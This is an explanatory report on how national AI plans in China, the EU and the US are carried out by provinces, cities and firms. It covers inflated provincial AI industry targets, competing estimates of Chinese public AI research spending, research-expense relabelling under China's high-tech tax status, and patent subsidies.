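# How central AI directives get implemented by local governments and firms

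## How a national AI plan reaches those who carry it out

A national AI plan sets out what a government wants from artificial intelligence over the next several years, such as an industry of a certain size or a certain amount of computing power. Provinces, cities, federal agencies, EU member states and companies do most of the building and buying needed to carry out these plans, and each has its own budget and its own superiors, voters or shareholders to satisfy.

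How much weight a figure in a national plan deserves depends mostly on who has to act on it and who pays for it. Readers abroad often take such figures as a measure of national strength. China's State Council, the country's cabinet, issued an AI plan in July 2017. According to MacroPolo's *How China's Massive AI Plan Actually Works* (2018), Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, pointed to the plan when he warned that the United States could fall behind China.

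### China: five tiers and one personnel department

China's administration has five tiers. Below the central government, *Laboratories of Autocracy* (Luo, Wang and Yang, 2025) counts 31 provincial-level units, 333 prefectures, 2,853 counties and 40,497 townships. About 300 of the prefectures are prefecture-level cities, which include smaller towns and countryside as well as the city itself. Each level has two chiefs, an administrative head such as a mayor and a Communist Party secretary. The Party's Organization Department manages the appointment, evaluation, promotion and demotion of officials at every level.

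Instructions pass through this hierarchy mostly as policy documents rather than laws. The National People's Congress passes laws, which have stable, general force. Government organs issue policy documents (five-year plans, work reports, directives) through a looser procedure, and officials obey them because they come from a superior. Provinces, prefectures and counties then write their own versions, with local rules and action plans that bind only within their own territory and cannot override anything from above. Some central directives set a firm national timetable, but most, according to Luo and colleagues, leave participation and timing to local discretion.

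The 2017 AI plan was a loose directive. MacroPolo's article, by the China analyst Matt Sheehan, contrasts it with the high-speed rail network, which looked similar on paper but was drawn up by central officials and built largely by state-owned companies, at a cost of around $360 billion over a decade. The AI plan's headline goals, including world leadership by 2030, fill 530 words in English translation. Another 6,704 words list things the central government would like someone to develop, from maritime robots to smart fisheries. A mayor can do little about "world leadership", but can pick something locally feasible from the list and subsidise it, buy it or host a demonstration. Sheehan called this a "wish list", but made an exception for AI chips and military work, which Beijing directs much more closely.

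*The Chinese approach to artificial intelligence* (Roberts, Cowls and colleagues, 2020) repeats Sheehan's reading of the plan as a wish list and cites him for it, so it is not independent support for that reading. It adds that the plan works as a stamp of approval, which makes it safer for a local government to back an AI project that might fail. In *China's Big AI Diffusion Plan is Here. Will it Work?*, written after the State Council's AI Plus document of August 2025, Sheehan describes such plans as "call-and-response", in which the leadership signals a priority and officials, companies and investors respond in the expectation of reward. The targets are often too vague to measure, but on this view that hardly matters, because the signal is enough to prompt a response.

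The central government supplies only part of the money local governments need to carry out its plans. Over the past decade it accounted for about 14 per cent of spending under China's general public budget, according to a calculation in Chen (2025), *China to Lift Share of Central Gov't Spending in New Five-Year Plan*. Local governments spent the rest but received only about half of the revenue, and they filled the gap with central transfers and debt. Cities therefore often carry out central plans with borrowed money or money they had to request from Beijing.

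### The European Union: goals in Brussels, budgets in the capitals

The European Commission cannot promote national ministers. Its main strategy for AI investment, the Coordinated Plan of 2018, was made jointly with the member states, and its best-known target is at least €20 billion a year by 2030. That sum includes both public and private investment, according to OECD's *Progress in Implementing the European Union Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence*. The Commission can fund part of a project and invite governments and companies to fund the rest. In 2018 it "encouraged" member states to write national strategies that included investment levels by mid-2019. At the time, five had a strategy with a dedicated budget, EUbusiness reported.

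The EU can afford to do little more than encourage its member states. Its budget was €174.4 billion in 2021, around 1 per cent of the Union's gross national income, while member states' own public spending averaged 51 per cent of theirs, according to *EU budget and general government expenditure* (2023) by the European Parliament's research service (EPRS). The Union's revenue also still relies heavily on national contributions, according to *EU Budgetary Outlook 2026* (Dobreva, Kowald and colleagues, 2026).

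An EU regulation such as the AI Act binds both firms and governments. The treaties oblige member states to apply it, and in practice national authorities do most of the inspecting and fining. By contrast, a member state can ignore an EU strategy without breaking the law. The Commission's later AI Continent Action Plan is a strategy, and CADE's *Commission sets out AI Continent Action Plan to scale Europe's AI capacity* notes that it contains no new legislation.

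In federal countries, member states form a further layer between the national government and those who carry out its plan. Germany's 16 states carry out most federal law and control fields such as schooling and policing. For *AI Federalism* (2021), Jobin, Güttel and colleagues searched the state governments' websites and found 40 policy documents dealing with AI, at least one for every state.

### The United States: a president who commands agencies

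An American AI plan is usually an executive order or a White House roadmap. ChinaTalk's *China's New AI Plan* compares the US AI Action Plan with China's AI Plus document and finds that both give high-level guidance for departments and ministries to carry out. The two plans differ in how far down that guidance reaches.

An executive order can direct the president's administration. Richards (2021) explains in *Executive Orders*, written for the Congressional Research Service, that an order has legal effect only where the Constitution or an act of Congress gives the president the relevant power, and that a later president can generally revoke it. An order also cannot direct federal spending that Congress has not approved, a limit listed in NACE's *What Is an Executive Order?*.

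Companies and states are mostly outside the president's chain of command. The National Constitution Center's *Defining the President's constitutional powers to issue executive orders* recounts how President Truman ordered the seizure of the country's steel mills in 1952, during a labour dispute in the Korean War. The Supreme Court struck the order down because neither the Constitution nor Congress had given him that power. In *Printz v. United States* (1997), the Court held that the federal government may not force state officers to run a federal programme. Congress can regulate firms by statute, and the federal government can attach conditions to grants and contracts. Without such a statute or condition, the president can only try to persuade companies and states.

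China's central government accounts for 14 per cent of spending in the general public budget, which puts it between the EU and decentralised federations such as the United States. *EU budget and general government expenditure* (EPRS, 2021) reports that the federal level in such federations usually accounts for at least half of public spending, while the EU budget accounted for some 2 per cent before the pandemic. Beijing makes up for its small share of direct spending with its control over officials' careers.

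### From a target to a working machine

Officials use "AI capacity" in announcements to mean five different quantities. A target is a figure that a plan sets for a given date, and it may have no funding. A pledge is a sum someone says they will spend. Disbursement is money paid out. Installed capacity is equipment in place, and officials usually state it at its theoretical peak. Utilisation is the share of that equipment doing useful work.

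A hypothetical city announces that it will have 10 EFLOPS of AI computing power by 2027. One EFLOPS is a billion billion calculations per second, and in this example the equipment for each EFLOPS costs 100 million yuan.

| Step | What happens in the invented city | Equivalent in EFLOPS |
|---|---|---|
| Target | The city's plan names 10 EFLOPS | 10 |
| Pledge | The city and a partner firm promise 800 million yuan | 8 |
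| Disbursement | They pay out 500 million | 5 |
| Installed capacity | 100 million goes on land and buildings, 400 million on machines | 4 |
| Utilisation | Customers use 30 per cent of the available time | 1.2 |

The last row is measured in card-hours, a card-hour being one chip available for one hour. If the 4 EFLOPS come from 10,000 chips, the centre can offer 240,000 card-hours a day, and customers who use 72,000 of them are using 30 per cent. An analyst who knew all this would discount the headline figure by 88 per cent. Nobody would have lied, because the mayor quoted the target, the partner firm quoted the pledge, and the data centre quoted the peak rating of its machines.

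Real figures do not always shrink, since private firms sometimes build more than any plan asked for, and a data centre that opens half empty may fill up later. But the gaps between what is promised, spent, built and used are familiar enough that officials have procedures for them. The EU's long-term budget separates commitments, which are permission to promise money, from payments, which are the expected outlays, according to the Robert Schuman Foundation's *Budget debate*. In China's five-year plan for 2026–2030, planners want a national network to route work to underused data centres, according to Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China in DigiChina's *Forum*. They would hardly need such a network if installed and used capacity were close.

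### Why implementers overstate, copy and re-label

Writers on China discuss promotion more than any other incentive. *An Anatomy of Industrial Involution in China* (Xie, 2025) describes how Beijing tightly controls personnel but gives local officials wide latitude in economic policy, judging them on both absolute results and performance relative to their peers. Officials in this position attend first to what their superiors can measure. In work by the political scientists Kevin O'Brien and Li Lianjiang, summarised in The Diplomat's *Changing Cadre Incentives* (2024), local leaders consistently put binding "hard" targets with measurable outcomes ahead of "soft" targets without them.

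Gross domestic product (GDP) growth was long the hardest target for local governments. Provinces typically set their growth targets above the national one, and cities often go above their province. Stanford SCCEI's *How China's GDP Targets Shape Its Economy*, a brief on a study by Jeffery Chang, Yuheng Wang and Wei Xiong, covers the period after 2010, when growth slowed and the targets became harder to meet. For each percentage point by which growth fell short, a province's infrastructure investment rose by about 0.4 per cent of its GDP, and city debt rose by 0.76 per cent of GDP. Reported growth also became a less reliable measure. Between 2002 and 2008 provincial growth moved together with listed firms' revenue and retail sales, as would be expected, but between 2011 and 2019 its correlation with firm revenue was close to zero. These findings are associations, and they concern GDP. AI targets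 probably leave more room for the same behaviour, since "AI industry" is much more loosely defined than output.

A computing centre suits a hard target well because an inspector can visit it and count the racks. It is much harder to establish whether the centre's customers did anything worthwhile, and the answer may come after the mayor has left the post. An official who must show results within a few years therefore has good reason to build first and look for users afterwards.

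Funds from Beijing are earmarked, which gives local officials a reason to relabel projects that don't fit. In June 2026 the Party's discipline commission publicised a case from Jiuquan, in Gansu province, where district officials had labelled a landscaping project as flood and water-pollution control to obtain 55.95 million yuan in special treasury bonds (Wei, 2026, *Just how far are China's local officials going in falsifying performance data?*). The city of Nanning overstated its 2024 revenue by 2.83 billion yuan. It had given 15 plots of land to three state-owned companies for free. It then assigned the plots a price, took "land allocation fees" from the companies, booked the fees as revenue and paid the money back as compensation, repeating this process up to 18 times for one plot. Neither case involves AI, and the commission picked both as examples, so they illustrate the methods but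 don't show how common they are.

China's largest tax, the value-added tax, raised 6.67 trillion yuan in 2024, over 38 per cent of all tax revenue. The authorities collect it where firms produce goods and services, not where people buy them. In Wang (2025), *Taxation shift eyes unified national mkt*, the fiscal researcher Yang Zhiyong argues that local governments therefore protect their own factories from better ones elsewhere. A city that builds the country's tenth robot plant still gains a tax base, even though the country may not need the plant. Roberts and colleagues add that local politicians expect the central government to bail out failed projects, citing the ports that coastal provinces built for prestige, which ended in overcapacity.

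Copying is also the safe choice for officials. Xie writes that a half-hearted response to a presidential priority can bring an anti-corruption investigation, while an official who backs the same industry as every neighbour has at least done as asked. Xie does not think the result is all waste, because companies that survive the intense competition at home have learned to scale up quickly on thin margins, and China now makes more than 60 per cent of the world's electric vehicles.

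Local governments can imitate a central plan even without a Party personnel system. Jobin and colleagues found that German states adopted the vocabulary of the national AI strategy soon after its release. Baden-Württemberg wanted an AI "ecosystem", Bavaria wanted Munich to be a world-class AI centre, and North Rhine-Westphalia also claimed a leading role. State politicians answer to voters, and where federal and state powers overlap, either level can easily take credit for what the other did.

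China's leaders know about the problem. From late February 2026 the Party ran a campaign on the "correct view of governance performance", directed against vanity projects and hidden risks, among other things. Analysts quoted in The Star's *China shifts cadre-appraisal metrics away from pure GDP growth, resetting mindsets* (2026) thought it might signal a move away from headline growth. By August the campaign had "basically concluded", according to Xinhua's *Xi stresses consolidating, expanding campaign on correct view of governance performance* (2026), and a Party meeting credited it with resolving prominent problems, though this was the Party's assessment of its own campaign. Xi Jinping also asked for better "differentiated" assessment of officials, which would change what they compete on but leave the competition in place. Xie had predicted, for much the same reason, that any relief from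 the 2025 drive against industrial overcapacity would be fleeting.

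## China's 2017 AI plan and the provinces' targets

The State Council's AI plan of July 2017 is a good test of these incentives because it set targets for the size of the industry, and many provinces then published their own. According to DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), the central government wanted the "core" AI industry, the statistical category for firms whose main business is AI, to exceed 150 billion yuan by 2020, 400 billion by 2025 and 1 trillion by 2030. Its targets for "related" industries, a looser category of business that AI is supposed to stimulate, were 1 trillion, 5 trillion and 10 trillion yuan for the same years.

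Even the 2020 target was steep. The plan included no estimate of the industry's size in 2017, but Caixin Global's *China Outlines Ambitions to Become World Leader in AI by 2025* (2017) cited an outside estimate of 15.2 billion yuan. By that estimate, the industry would have to grow tenfold in about three years to meet the target.

### Adding up the provincial targets

Jeffrey Ding, who studies Chinese technology policy, noted in an essay for the British innovation foundation Nesta that local governments' share of China's public spending on science and technology rose from 48 per cent in 2007–2011 to 59 per cent in 2015–2016. By the end of 2018, more than 20 provinces had issued at least 30 policies to support AI. Ding added up the local targets for the size of the core AI industry by 2020 and got 429 billion yuan, about 2.9 times the national target of 150 billion. His total excludes places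 that published no figure.

Other researchers got similar results. Zeng (2020), in *China's Artificial Intelligence Innovation*, found targets totaling 344 billion yuan in the plans of 11 provinces. Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh, in *Development of New Generation of Artificial Intelligence in China*, found 432 billion in 13. Beijing accounts for most of the difference. Zeng lists the city's target as 50 billion yuan. Khanal and colleagues had no Beijing figure for 2020, so they estimated 112 billion by working back from a later target using an annual growth rate. With Zeng's figure for Beijing, their total would be 370 billion, still almost two and a half times the national target.

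Ding also considered Sichuan's target infeasible. In the Nesta essay he wrote that it was double Beijing's, although Beijing had more than 20 times as many AI firms. Other sources don't support the doubling. Zeng lists a 2020 target of 50 billion yuan for both places, and Khanal and colleagues put Sichuan's at less than half of Beijing's. In their table Sichuan's target reaches 100 billion only in 2025, so Ding may have compared figures for different years. His underlying point still holds, because on Zeng's list Sichuan had the same target as Beijing with less than a twentieth of its AI firms.

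Some of the excess probably reflects the same habit seen in provincial GDP targets, but rivalry probably accounts for more of it. Zeng describes provinces offering similar tax benefits, cheap rents and subsidies to attract the same companies, investors and engineers. In 2018 at least eight provinces and cities held AI conferences and competed to get the same few internet entrepreneurs on stage. If two cities each expect the same company to move in, both will count its future revenue, though at most one will receive it.

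The targets were also high relative to the size of the existing industry. Zeng reports one widely cited estimate of 57 billion yuan for the core industry in 2019. Forecasts for 2020 ranged from 40 billion to 160 billion yuan, and most were well below the national goal of 150 billion. Shanghai's target of 100 billion and Sichuan's of 50 billion would together have met that goal.

### Tianjin's "$15 billion" and what the government spent

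Announcements about money misled foreign readers too. In 2018 the city of Tianjin announced a $15 billion fund for the AI industry, and commentators compared US government spending on AI research unfavourably with it. Colvin, Liu and colleagues (2020) explained why the comparison was flawed in *A Brief Examination of Chinese Government Expenditures on Artificial Intelligence R&D*, written for the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit that does research for the US government. The American figure was annual federal spending on research, while Tianjin's was a pledge by one city. The pledge did not appear to be annual, to focus on research, to come from the central government or to have been paid out.

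*Chinese Public AI R&D Spending* (Acharya and Arnold 2019), a paper for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) in Washington, cites reports that China's state-backed investment funds had raised no more than a third of what they had announced by late 2018. Most such funds spend their capital over up to ten years. If Tianjin's fund followed that pattern, its $15 billion would become roughly $500 million a year, and more of that would go into company shares and industrial projects than into research.

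Acharya and Arnold also estimated how much China's central and local governments together spent on AI research in 2018. They multiplied the finance ministry's totals for research spending by the share of AI projects in two programmes that publish project descriptions. That share was roughly 1 to 3 per cent for basic research and 3 to 10 per cent for applied research and development. After adding a much rougher guess for the military, they got a range of $2.0 billion to $8.4 billion, which they asked readers to treat only as an order of magnitude. They were fairly confident that the total was not in the tens of billions. The belief that it was had spread partly because a US Air Force general, VeraLinn Jamieson, said in 2018 that Chinese spending on AI systems would reach at least $70 billion by 2020. Commentators often took this to mean government spending on research, though she had not said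 that the money would come from the government or go to research.

Colvin and colleagues reached a far smaller estimate of $138 million for 2018, which they called a lower bound. They counted only civilian awards that they could identify in three central programmes, and only projects that were mainly about AI under the definition the US government uses for its own budget. They calculated that CSET's method gives $211 million to $452 million for the same programmes, so the two estimates for those programmes are within a factor of about three. The rest of CSET's multibillion-dollar estimate is extrapolated to programmes that publish too little to check. Colvin and colleagues declined to extrapolate because they judged that no credible national total was possible. The two programmes with usable data covered only about a tenth of the $60 billion that Chinese governments spent on civilian research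 that year.

Both papers cast doubt on the idea that China spends far more public money on AI research than the United States. For its 2020 budget, the US government counted $654 million of civilian research classed mainly as AI and another $319 million of AI research within other categories, while the Pentagon planned to spend about $4 billion. CSET's range for China is of the same order of magnitude. But Gregory Allen of the Center for a New American Security had written in 2019 that China showed "significantly greater levels of strategic focus and funding". CSET's *China's AI Spending Difficult to Compare, Harder to Assess* cites his judgement alongside the institute's findings.

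The 2018 estimates are also old. According to *Measuring the US-China AI Gap*, by the security company Recorded Future, China's government-led AI funding probably exceeded that of the US federal and state governments by early 2025, though American private investment was far larger than Chinese.

### Did Beijing lead or follow?

Zeng argues more broadly that the 2017 plan upgraded what local governments were already doing. He cites a Chinese industry report's count that 14 provinces issued 20 AI plans in 2015 and 2016. All 14 issued more after July 2017, and many of the new plans were modified versions of the old ones. Rebranding let a province present existing projects as a response to Beijing and ask for central support. China's technology giants had also put a great deal of time and money into AI well before the government set targets, according to Triolo and Goodrich (2018) in *From Riding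 a Wave to Full Steam Ahead*. Zeng adds that four central agencies were fighting over who ran AI policy.

Many foreign analysts saw a coordinated national drive instead. Zeng quotes a 2019 report for the US Congress, which said most analysts believed China's "unified, whole-of-government effort" gave it an advantage over the United States. He also quotes the researchers Ives and Holzmann, who accepted that Beijing's approach could waste resources but thought it mobilised huge amounts of capital and labour towards a specific target. Chinese state media describe the system in similar terms. Xinhua's *China unfolds AI landscape with diversified local strengths* (2026) called the industry "locally tailored but nationally coordinated".

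Zeng's dates are weaker evidence than they seem, because some of the 20 local plans may have been responses to earlier signals from the central government. His main example of an early local plan, which Guangdong published in February 2016, was about intelligent manufacturing. Beijing had already issued its own documents on that subject, including a 2015 Internet Plus plan that Khanal and colleagues identify as the first long-term central plan to name AI as a growth sector. Zeng also dates the first provincial AI plans to 2009, which probably means he defines an AI plan broadly.

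The burst of policies after July 2017 is also hard to explain without the State Council's plan. Some local governments and firms had already begun work on AI, and the plan made it a priority for provinces that had not. DigiChina's *AI Politics Is Local* (2020) describes the pattern as "top-down directives and bottom-up execution", using Beijing as its example. The State Council had asked for AI clusters in general terms. To carry this out, the science ministry and the Beijing city government announced a joint plan in November 2018 and set up the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence with leading universities and companies such as Baidu and ByteDance. By January 2020 the academy had chosen 65 of a planned 300 researchers and given them generous stipends and a nearly free choice of topic.

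### Which provinces moved first, and what they wanted

Khanal and colleagues studied the provincial response more systematically. They collected 580 provincial policy documents on AI from 2017 to 2022, recorded how long each province took to issue a long-term plan citing the national one, and counted the policies that followed. To explain the differences, they used fuzzy-set qualitative comparative analysis, a method for small numbers of cases. They scored each province from 0 to 1 on the strength of its private AI sector, the strength of its universities, its income per head and its political weight, which they based on its ties to full members of the Party's Central Committee. They then looked for combinations of scores that regularly occurred with an outcome such as issuing a plan quickly.

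By May 2023, 24 of the 31 provincial-level units had issued a plan. Guizhou, a poor province in the south-west, took 70 days, while Beijing took 2,123 days, or nearly six years. Provinces that combined a strong private sector and political weight with weaker universities tended to issue plans quickly. These were Anhui, Fujian, Guangdong and Shandong.

This finding is shaky. In the article's table, Guangdong took 368 days and Anhui 623, making them 13th and 18th fastest of the 24. The dates also contain errors. The article gives July 2020 for Anhui's plan, which is more than 1,100 days after the national one, not 623. In a simpler comparison by the same researchers, stronger provinces generally took longer. The researchers suggest that weaker provinces copied the central text to show loyalty, while stronger ones took time to adapt it.

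The follow-up policies partly fit that explanation. Guizhou and Qinghai, both poor provinces that adopted plans early, issued four and three AI policies in the period, while Shanghai, which took 412 days to issue its plan, issued 31. But Zhejiang, a rich province, took only 136 days and issued 15 policies. Guangxi, a poorer region on the Vietnamese border, issued 20, which Khanal and colleagues attribute to leaders who hoped to sell AI services to South-East Asia. The date of a province's plan is also a poor guide to its capacity, since Beijing issued its plan last and had the strongest AI companies and universities in the country.

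The evidence is clearer that the provinces had different aims from the central government. The national plan has 14 references to international competition or competitiveness, 8 to national security and 11 to defence. All the provincial plans combined have 11, 4 and 14. The provincial references to defence came mostly from provinces with large arms industries, such as Shaanxi and Sichuan, which saw it as a market. Anhui wrote about competition with other provinces, and a main reason it gave for having an AI plan was that some of them already had one. Central planners also wanted breakthroughs in basic theory, whereas the provincial plans dealt mainly with applications and enterprises.

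Word counts are limited evidence here, because national security is not a province's job and a provincial plan would not be expected to mention it. But the pattern is consistent with the targets. A province that sees AI as a competition with its neighbours for firms and growth has a strong incentive to publish a high target and none to reconcile it with other provinces' targets.

### Has China met the targets?

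In March 2026, the industry minister, Li Lecheng, said China's core AI industry exceeded 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025, according to Xinhua's *China's core AI industry scale tops 1.2 trln yuan in 2025* (2026). Taken at face value, that is more than three times the 2025 target of 400 billion yuan, and it also exceeds the State Council's 2030 target of 1 trillion.

The number appears to come from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under Li's ministry. In its annual industry report, *人工智能产业发展研究报告（2025年）* (2026), CAICT calculated a core industry of over 900 billion yuan for 2024 and expected over 1.2 trillion for 2025. A ministry official still quoted 1.2 trillion in December 2026, in Xinhua's *China's core AI industry tops 1.2 trillion yuan* (2026), although the number of AI firms had by then risen from 6,200 to 6,600.

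The provincial figures add up to more than the national one. Wang and Kang (2025), in *北京AI产业规模今年将超4500亿元*, cite a city white paper that put the size of Beijing's AI industry at 215.2 billion yuan in the first half of 2025 and forecast more than 450 billion for the year. Xinhua reported the Shanghai and Guangdong results below in August 2026, and the provincial targets come from Khanal and colleagues.

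| Place | Target for 2025 (billion yuan) | Reported for 2025 (billion yuan) | What the reported figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 400 | over 1,200 | Core AI industry, as estimated by CAICT |
| Beijing | 300, worked out from a target for another year | over 450 | Core AI industry, forecast in November 2025 |
| Shanghai | none listed | over 637 | Output of 394 larger AI firms |
| Guangdong | 150 | over 300 | Core AI industry |

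The targets for Beijing, Shanghai and Guangdong add up to about 1.39 trillion yuan, which is about 190 billion more than the national target, even without the other 28 provincial-level units.

This could happen without anyone inventing figures. Shanghai's figure, the largest, is not labelled "core"; the city's original AI plan used the term "important AI industry" instead, as Khanal and colleagues note. The 637 billion yuan is the output of AI firms with yearly sales of at least 20 million yuan, a threshold reported by Xinhua's Korean service. Suppose a company sells 10 billion yuan of electronics a year, of which 2 billion depends on AI. A count of AI products would include 2 billion, while a count of AI companies' output would include either 10 billion or nothing, depending on how the company is classified. Shanghai's figure has also changed. In January 2026 the city's economic commission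 had estimated more than 550 billion yuan for the same year, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai AI sector generates an estimate of over $78 billion in 2025* (2026).

If Shanghai is left out, Beijing and Guangdong together make up 750 billion of the 1.2 trillion, which is at least possible. But figures labelled "core" may not be measured the same way either. Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Developed into "Top AI City"* (2025) put the city's core industry at nearly 350 billion yuan in 2024 and called this half of the national total. That would make the national total about 700 billion, at least 200 billion less than CAICT's figure for the same year. Double counting may add to the problem. If the totals are sales, a chip that a Shanghai firm sells to a Beijing cloud company is counted in Shanghai and again in the price of the Beijing company's service. A group with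 offices in several cities may also be counted in more than one city's total.

CAICT defines the national AI industry broadly. Xinhua's *China's AI industry tops 1.2 trln yuan in 2025, up 40 pct* (2026) reports CAICT's estimate that applications made up 55 per cent of the AI industry chain. Much of that could as easily count as "related" industry, for which the 2025 target was 5 trillion yuan. If that share applies to the 1.2 trillion, excluding all applications would reduce the core industry to about 540 billion. On that count, China still passed its 2025 target of 400 billion but was only about halfway to its 2030 target of 1 trillion. China therefore probably met the 2025 target, but whether it reached the 2030 target early depends on what counts as core.

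The industry's growth rate is harder to establish. Zeng cites a figure of 57 billion yuan for 2019, while CAICT reports 900 billion for 2024, up 24 per cent on the previous year. Together, these figures imply growth of nearly 90 per cent a year from 2019 to 2023. Some of that growth is real, but the two estimates come from different bodies and almost certainly measure different things.

The provinces' own targets raise the same uncertainty. The eight provincial governments with figures in Khanal and colleagues' table had a combined 2025 target of 704 billion yuan, 1.8 times the national target. That total looked inflated when they set it, but it is now well below the official national result. Guangdong reports twice its target. Either the provinces set their targets too low, which would be unusual for them, or the definition of the industry widened as the industry grew. Beijing's goal for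 2026 is more than 550 billion yuan, and the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Strives to Grow AI Industry Scale to over 550 Billion Yuan* (2026) no longer uses the word "core".

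## Tax breaks, patent subsidies and inflated research figures in China

Official Chinese totals can mislead when their definitions are vague. They can also mislead because governments pay firms and promote officials for reaching particular numbers, which changes both what people do and what they report. Economists have studied this closely for a tax cut for research spending, patent subsidies and local GDP. None of these is specific to AI, but research budgets and patent counts are common measures of a country's strength in AI.

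### High-tech enterprise status

China's standard corporate income tax rate has been 25 per cent since 2008, and a firm with high-tech enterprise status pays 15 per cent. To qualify, a firm must have spent a minimum share of its sales on research over the past three accounting years. Under the national rules, the Ministry of Science and Technology's *高新技术企业认定管理办法* (2016), the minimum is 5 per cent for firms with latest annual sales of up to 50 million yuan, 4 per cent for sales of up to 200 million and 3 per cent above that. At least 10 per cent of staff must work on research or related technical work, and high-tech products must bring in at least 60 per cent of revenue. The firm must also own the intellectual property behind its main products, but it may have bought that property.

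Under the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Science and Technology's *Notice on high-tech enterprise accreditation and management in 2026* (2026), a firm first assesses itself, then submits three years of accounts and tax returns with a special audit of its research spending. District agencies organise an expert review, the city decides, and the names of successful firms are posted online for ten working days in case anyone objects. The certificate lasts three years.

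Some local governments add cash. Yangpu, a district of Shanghai, pays a firm 200,000 yuan when it first gains the status there and 50,000 yuan when it renews, according to the Yangpu District Science, Technology and Economy Commission's *杨浦区高新技术企业资助办法* (2026). The districts therefore have a stake in applications they help review. Shanghai also says in its notice that it does not support firms moving between districts to collect subsidies, which suggests that some had tried it.

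An invented firm shows why the threshold matters so much. It has annual sales of 300 million yuan, spends 8 million on research and makes a profit of 40 million. Its research spending is 2.7 per cent of sales, 1 million yuan short of the 3 per cent it needs. The table compares its options for a year in which it could hold the certificate, ignoring other tax reliefs and any later return on the research.

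| What the firm does | Reported research (million yuan) | Profit before tax | Tax | Profit after tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 | 40 | 10 | 30 |
| Spends 1 million more on research | 9 | 39 | 5.85 | 33.15 |
| Relabels 1 million of office costs as research | 9 | 40 | 6 | 34 |

The ninth million yuan of reported research spending lowers the tax rate on the firm's entire profit, but a tenth would not lower it further. Economists call this kind of jump a notch and the clustering of firms just above it bunching. If it goes undetected, relabelling other expenses as research leaves the firm 850,000 yuan a year better off than doing real research.

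For a firm far below the threshold, relabelling may be the only profitable way to qualify. If the invented firm had the same profit but spent only 3 million on research, it would need to spend another 6 million to qualify. Doing so would leave it with 28.9 million after tax, less than the 30 million it earns without the certificate. Real research also costs money up front, because the firm has to meet the ratio over three years before it sees any tax saving.

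### How much of the research was real

*Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) uses tax records from 2008 to 2011 covering about 300,000 manufacturing firms a year. Small firms then needed a research share of 6 per cent, rather than today's 5. Firms bunched at 6, 4 and 3 per cent, with each size group bunching only at its own threshold. Before a 2008 tax reform, the threshold was 5 per cent for all firms, and they bunched there.

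Foreign-owned firms already had low tax rates until 2008, and the large ones showed no clear bunching. After the reform abolished their special rates, the large ones began to bunch at 3 per cent, like large Chinese firms. This change is hard to explain except by the tax cut.

To estimate how research spending would have been distributed without the tax cut, the researchers fitted a smooth curve to data from firms too far from the threshold to react to it. In 2011, average reported research spending in the affected range was 25 per cent higher than this estimate among large firms, 17 per cent higher among medium-sized firms and 10 per cent higher among small ones.

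Chinese accounting rules made it possible to look for relabelling because they count research as an administrative expense, alongside office salaries, travel and equipment. If a firm reclassifies its travel bill as research, its other administrative expenses fall by the same amount. These other expenses fell sharply at the threshold. Among large firms, the drop was 0.8 per cent of sales, more than a quarter of the research spending a firm needed to qualify.

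Firms could also have raised their ratio by understating sales, but Chen, Liu and colleagues found no sign of this. Under value-added tax, a firm's business partners keep invoices, which makes its sales harder to hide. Managers may also have been reluctant to report low sales because others judge them by sales.

Firms that seek the status differ from those that don't, so the drop in administrative expenses is not enough on its own to measure relabelling. The researchers therefore built a model in which each firm decides whether to seek the status, how much research to do and how much to relabel. They adjusted it until its simulated firms matched the data for large firms, which do more than 80 per cent of the research. In the model, relabelled expenses average 24.2 per cent of the research reported by firms that respond to the tax cut. The share is 4.3 per cent at the tenth percentile of these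 firms and 42.3 per cent at the ninetieth. The median responding firm also increases its real research by 16.4 per cent.

The 24.2 per cent is a share of all the research spending these firms report, including what they would have spent anyway, so the relabelled share of the increase is larger. Suppose a firm would spend 10 million yuan without the tax cut and both typical figures apply to it. Its real research spending rises to 11.6 million, but it reports 15.4 million. About 30 per cent of the 5.4 million increase is real and 70 per cent is relabelled. This calculation is rough because it combines a median with an average, but it suggests that most of the reported increase was relabelling.

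Some apparent relabelling may be firms correctly recording research that they had filed under general expenses before the tax cut. When Chen, Liu and colleagues assumed that a quarter of the drop in administrative expenses was genuine, their other estimates hardly changed.

There is also a decent case for the programme. Doubling real research raised a firm's productivity by about 9 per cent, within the range found by earlier studies, mostly of rich countries. A threshold may also work better than a tax credit open to every firm, because inspectors can concentrate on the few firms that apply. In the simulations, a tax credit was a far cheaper way to get real research if no firms relabelled, but a more expensive one if they relabelled as much as they did under the Chinese scheme. Whether the scheme was worth its cost depends on how much other firms learn from the research. In the model, welfare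 falls by 0.14 per cent if they learn nothing and rises by 0.27 per cent if they learn as much as some studies of other countries suggest.

The tax records are now 15 years old or more, and the checks have since become stricter, at least in the written rules. Shanghai requires applicants to explain any difference between their application and their tax returns. It rejects audit reports that lack a code from a national register, and a firm caught lying loses its status and has to repay the tax it saved. But comparing an application with a tax return would not catch the relabelling in the study, because the firms had relabelled the expenses in the tax returns themselves. The special audit is more likely to catch it, but the firm chooses and pays the auditor.

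The relabelled money probably ends up in national research statistics too. A firm that has told the tax office it spent 9 million yuan on research has little reason to tell statisticians 8 million. The National Bureau of Statistics' *研发创新统计报表制度* (2026), the reporting rules for its research survey, warns of fines of up to 100,000 yuan for false returns and up to 500,000 in serious cases. Even the larger fine is well below the 4 million yuan a year that the invented firm saves in tax by relabelling.

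### Patents

Patents are even easier to count than research spending, and for years local governments set targets for them and paid firms to file them. If a city pays 3,000 yuan for every patent regardless of its value, a firm with one good idea can collect more by splitting it into five applications.

The political economist Yuen Yuen Ang and three co-authors found evidence that the targets and political competition together led local governments to put relatively more effort into patents that were not novel, and possibly junk, than into novel ones. Nationally, the number of patents surged while the proportion of novel ones fell. One would expect this pattern if officials were responding to the number of patents, since a trivial patent adds as much to the total as a novel one.

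*Haste Makes Waste?*, a study based on an economic model of competing firms, estimates that subsidies based on quantity caused 29 per cent of the surge in patents after 2008 and 56 per cent of the fall in the share of radical inventions. If that is right, most of the growth in patents had other causes, but the subsidies caused much of the decline in quality. The model also implies that they lowered annual productivity growth by 0.19 percentage points. That estimate depends on many assumptions about how inventions raise productivity, so it is less certain than the fall in the share of novel patents.

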